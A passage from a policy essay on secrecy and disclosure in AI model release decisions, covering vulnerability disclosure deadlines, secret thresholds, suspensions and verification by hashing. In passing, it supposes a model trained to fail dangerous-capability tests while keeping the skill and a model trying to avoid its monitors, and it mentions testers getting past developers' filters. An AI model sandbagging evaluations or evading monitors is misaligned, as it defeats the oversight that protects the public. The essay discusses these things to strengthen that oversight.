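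Delay works best for information that loses its value quickly. Outsourcing-Pharma's *EMA data transparency regulation upheld in ‘landmark rulings’* (2018) reports that PTC itself argued only for keeping information confidential until disclosure would no longer harm its legitimate commercial interests. Developers replace their models within months, so rivals can soon learn very little from a detailed score for an old model. Readers who get the score six months late can still find errors and hold the company to its reasoning the next time. But they can't use it to decide whether to rely on the model at launch, and they may never see it if the company alone decides when the harm has passed. A developer could prevent indefinite delay by announcing a publication date with each redaction and giving a regulator the full text at launch, so that nobody can rewrite it in the meantime.

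## Security reasons for secrecy

Security is often a better reason for secrecy than commercial interest, because someone who learns how to get past a model's safeguards can hurt people with no connection to the developer, while a rival that learns a trade secret can take the developer's customers. Security claims are also harder to check, because companies and officials can say that explaining the danger would make it worse.

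In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or a general idea that a skilled person could develop. Even a warning about something already public can help an attacker by showing which of many possibilities is most worth trying. Bostrom doesn't weigh these harms against the benefits of openness, and he notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

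### Five kinds of sensitive information

The security-sensitive material behind a release or approval decision is mostly of five kinds:

| Kind of information | Who would gain from publication | How long the danger lasts | What to say instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that helps build weapons | People skilled enough to use it but not to discover it | Possibly decades, because nobody can recall it | The type of weapon, whom the model could help, and its score against the threshold |
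| Unfixed weaknesses in software or safeguards | Attackers, but also users who could protect themselves | Until users have a fix | The product, the type of misuse, and when the details will come out |
| Contents of tests | Developers that want a better result | Until the tester retires the questions | The skill tested, the number of tasks, the limit and some retired questions |
| The developer's own defences | Attackers, and perhaps a model trying to avoid its monitors | Until the developer replaces them | What the defences should stop, how often they do, and who tried to break them |
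| Classified information | Mainly foreign governments | It varies, but officials set a date or event for release | Who classified it, until when, and what type of harm they fear |

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) suggests how to weigh publication's benefit to attackers against its benefit to defenders. Attackers benefit only if they can use the information and wouldn't have got it anyway, while defenders benefit only if a fix exists and can reach the people who need it.

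By this test, the case for secrecy is strongest for knowledge that helps build weapons. Someone who learns how to make a virus more dangerous can act on it, while defenders may have no way to counter it. After decades of work, for example, scientists still don't have an HIV vaccine. People who want to publish such research sometimes argue that somebody else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to set that argument aside and ask what rule they would want their whole field to follow.

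A developer can explain a release without revealing any of this knowledge. For example, no one learned a laboratory technique from the biology scores and thresholds that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra.

The case for keeping defences secret is harder to judge. An attacker who has a copy of a filter can keep trying in private until something gets through. When the team behind Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, removed the articles that its own detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. But a defence that only its designers have examined may have faults they have missed. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American testing institutes non-public versions of their filters. The testers found several ways past them, and the companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards.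 This way, a developer can get much of the benefit of criticism while telling the public only how well a filter performs.

Classification is a legal status that officials can give to any of the other four kinds. Readers can tell from the label that an official predicted harm to national security, but not whether that harm would come from a weapon design, a software flaw or a foreign government learning what American spies know.

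### Deadlines for secrecy in software security

Software researchers have long used temporary secrecy. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, allows time for a fix and then publishes the details.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes it even if users have no fix. The team introduced this deadline because its researchers had spent more than a decade letting makers choose the timing, and had seen many fixes take over six months and some flaws never get fixed (Project Zero, 2019). By July 2025, it had closed 2,131 cases under this rule and had published only 95 flaws without a fix. It had extended the deadline for ten flaws or groups of flaws, all of which it lists. These are the team's own figures, and it had no comparison group,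 so they can't show exactly how much difference the deadline made.

AI has since made long periods of secrecy less useful, because attackers can now use it to find undisclosed flaws themselves or to work out what a flaw was from the fix. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the maker has fixed it. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

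Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives similar reasons for cutting the company's own disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws it reports in January 2027. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a seven-day period for flaws that attackers are already using.

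A calculation with invented figures illustrates why the periods are getting shorter. If someone else has a 2% chance of finding a flaw in any month, there is a 94% chance that nobody else finds it within three months ($0.98^3$). If the monthly chance rises to 20%, the chance that nobody else finds it falls to 51% ($0.8^3$). In about half of cases, then, someone outside would know about the flaw before the 90 days were up, while users would still have had no warning.

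Shorter deadlines also put more strain on the people who maintain software. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that they "are just going to burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source software and knew of fixes for 629 of them, or about 12%. Some of the reports were only days old and others may be false alarms, but maintainers still have many to work through.

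### Where the comparison with AI models fails

A software update can remove a flaw completely, but developers can seldom fully remove a weakness in a model's safeguards. Even Anthropic's new filter for Claude Fable 5 didn't block every attempt. If a developer has published the model's weights, it can't update copies that others have downloaded.

A weakness may also affect several companies' models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) therefore proposes centres that would pass reports of AI flaws to everyone affected, and *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes coordination as particularly hard when a flaw affects several systems. If the first company to finish its fix publishes the details, it puts the slower companies' users at risk.

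Researchers who find a flaw also don't always have anyone to report it to. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 44% of the companies didn't mention reports about AI flaws, and another 39% rejected such reports or had no channel for them. The large developers do better. Anthropic, for example, has a private form for reporting general ways around its safeguards against biological threats.

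Some misuse has no technical fix. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publishing AI research probably does less for security than publishing software flaws does. A fixed deadline for disclosing weapons knowledge could simply set the date on which the harm begins.

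That conclusion applies less to the reasons for a release. The paper deals with research results, code and models, which are far more useful to an attacker than a statement of reasons. It also sets aside benefits unrelated to security, and it notes that openness currently allows people to hold AI companies accountable.

### Secret thresholds and secret tests

The US government keeps the thresholds and tests in its model reviews secret. One argument for such secrecy is that developers would tune their models to any published criteria.

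An AI developer that knows the test questions for a dangerous skill could train a model to fail them while keeping the skill. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests in a similar way. Software in its diesel cars turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected the official test and turned them down on the road. There, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of some pollutants, according to US regulators in 2015.

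But Volkswagen took advantage of a predictable test, and keeping the emissions limit secret wouldn't have stopped the company. Researchers from West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on the road and, because they knew the limit, could see that the results were far too high.

The same applies to Heron, the invented model with a promised limit of 20% on its intrusion tasks. Suppose a regulator sets this limit instead, and the developer hasn't seen the tasks. The developer can get under the limit by making the model less capable, which is what the regulator wants. It could also train the model to fail anything that resembles a test, but it could do that without knowing the limit. Publishing the limit lets the developer aim for 19%, but if 19% is too dangerous, the regulator should lower the limit or add a safety margin.

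A better argument for secrecy is that a threshold can reveal what the government knows. If officials say that a model becomes dangerous once it can break into a particular type of system, they also tell foreign governments that this type of system is vulnerable. They could often avoid this by describing the skill in general terms, as OpenAI does in its definition of Critical.

One objection to these arguments is that a rule nobody can read can't guide anyone's conduct. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king who promised to decide every case by a legal code but kept the code a state secret, so his subjects couldn't plan their lives by it. Heron's developer would have much the same problem with a secret threshold, because it couldn't tell whether to build stronger safeguards, delay its next model or prepare for a government review.

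Nobody outside the government could check whether the rule was fair, either. Suppose officials hold back Heron and approve a rival that does better on every public test of hacking skill. They may have good evidence that Heron is more dangerous, or they may prefer the rival. Publishing the threshold and both models' scores would let outsiders see which explanation was more likely.

A government can publish a threshold without publishing the test questions, much as US tax authorities publish tax rates but keep secret the formula they use to choose which returns to audit. The comparison isn't exact, because taxpayers can work out what they owe from the published rules, while a developer can't work out its score without something like the test. A threshold of "20% of a secret set of tasks" would mean little to a developer, so the regulator would also have to describe the tasks, say how long they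 take a human expert, and release some retired ones for practice.

How testers run a test is also mostly safe to publish, including how many attempts and what tools they give the model. Readers need this information because better tools can raise a score, as they did for Heron.

Outsiders can find serious faults without seeing live test questions. The most important objection in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* was to the company's published argument, not to its tests.

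### When officials can't describe the weakness

A government may suspend a model over a weakness that it can't describe without helping people exploit it. Suppose testers find a way to get the model to help with serious cyberattacks, and the method might work on other companies' models. The developers need several weeks to fix the weakness, and until then even a rough description would help a skilled attacker find the method.

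Officials might worry that announcing anything would help attackers. Project Zero faced the same worry in 2025, when it began to announce each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the product's maker. The announcement names the maker, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details. Willis (2025) called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". In early November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed recent reports about parts of Apple's software, with publication dates in January.

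Project Zero reasons that all complex software has flaws, so attackers learn little from hearing that one exists. They would learn more from a suspension, because a government is unlikely to suspend a model over a minor flaw. But officials can't keep a suspension secret if millions of people use the model, so saying nothing wouldn't hide much. It might even make attackers more interested, since Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to hide an idea can convince an adversary that it is valuable.

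Officials could safely publish at least the following about Heron. The law and the details are invented.

| What to disclose | Example | What outsiders could then check |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | "Section 4 of the Model Safety Act allows us to suspend a model for up to 30 days." | Whether officials have the power they are using |
| Type of risk | "Users could get help with cyberattacks that the safeguards should block." | Whether the order fits the risk |
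| Standard applied | "We suspend a model if a weakness gives attackers much more help than tools already in public use." | Whether officials treat similar models alike |
| Who tested | "The government's testing institute repeated the finding on 4 May." | Whether a competent body confirmed it |
| What would lift the order | "The order ends when the institute finds that the method fails in at least 99% of attempts, or on 3 June unless we renew it." | Whether officials keep to their own conditions |

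Officials may think that even naming the type of risk would reveal too much. They could then name a broader category, such as cybersecurity, but "national security" would be too broad because it could justify almost any order. The June order against Fable 5 contained only the first of the five items and a very general version of the second.

Officials can tell some people more than they tell the public. The developer needs the full details in writing because it has to fix the weakness and may dispute the finding. Other developers need enough detail to test their own models for the same weakness. If the developer sues, a judge can read the evidence in private.

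American law already gives some companies a right to see part of the evidence behind a security decision against them. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell its wind farms near a navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it before losing its property. The company had no right to the classified evidence, and the ruling gave the public no rights. A court might not apply the same reasoning to a short suspension or an export control.

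Deciding who else should know is harder. In 2026 Anthropic began to let the selected partners in Project Glasswing, who use Claude Mythos Preview, share the flaws they find with people outside the programme. Financial regulators had privately pressed for this because the programme excluded most of them, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties before publication because, in its experience, early sharing makes leaks more likely, slows fixes and relies on inconsistent rules about who is included. Officials should therefore tell only people who can fix the weakness, protect others from it or check the decision.

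### Remedies for security secrecy

Officials can put the secret parts of a report in a classified annex and publish the rest. This works well if the public part still contains the five items in the table. Otherwise officials can move anything awkward into the annex and publish a few pages of background. They should also have to say whether they would have reached the same decision without the material in the annex, so readers know how much of the decision they have to take on trust.

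Security-cleared reviewers can read the annex on the public's behalf. Similarly, in some British national security cases, a cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the person it concerns. After seeing it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission, so they may never hear an innocent explanation. A reviewer of Heron's suspension who couldn't speak to the developer's engineers might likewise not learn that a new filter already blocked the attack. The government also decides who gets a clearance, and in the United States it rarely clears people who aren't citizens, which rules out many AI researchers.

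Legislative oversight committees have more power, because they can summon officials, question them in closed hearings and threaten their budgets. The US Senate's intelligence committee spent years investigating the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. In December 2014 it published a redacted summary of more than 500 pages, which concluded that the CIA had given Congress inaccurate information. The CIA had misinformed the committee itself for years, and the committee uncovered this long after the events. Developers replace AI models within months, so to have much effect on a suspension, a committee would need technical staff and a right to prompt notice of each one.

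Publishing the details after a fix suits most weaknesses in software and safeguards, but someone has to decide when the weakness is fixed. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero often had to contact a product's maker several times before the two agreed on whether a weakness was fixed, and its new policy sets the time of publication by date alone. Agreeing on whether a safeguard is fixed could take even longer, since even a good one lets some attempts through.

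Automatic expiry avoids that argument because the secrecy ends on a set date unless officials publicly extend it and give a reason. American classification rules already require officials to set a date or event for release. If they can't choose an earlier date, the default is ten years. They can extend this to 25 years for especially sensitive material, and keep key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction secret for longer. Ten years makes sense for some intelligence sources but is too long for the score of a model that its developer will retire next year. Officials could instead tie the score's release to an event, such as the retirement of the model or the test.

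An expiry date does little if the body that wants secrecy can ignore it. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't published some serious flaws that were past its 90-day deadline, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. That may have been right for users, but the company was relaxing its own rule. A government should have to persuade someone else, such as a judge or an inspector general, before it extends secrecy around a suspension.

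Officials could also rewrite a secret document before they publish it. Anthropic guards against this with a public ledger of the flaws it has found. For each flaw it publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the text describing the flaw. Changing even one word would produce a different hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the text. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

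A government could do the same with a secret threshold or its full reasons for a suspension by publishing a hash on the day it acts. If the document is short, the government would have to add a long string of random characters before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone who guessed the document's text, such as "20%", could calculate the hash and confirm the guess.
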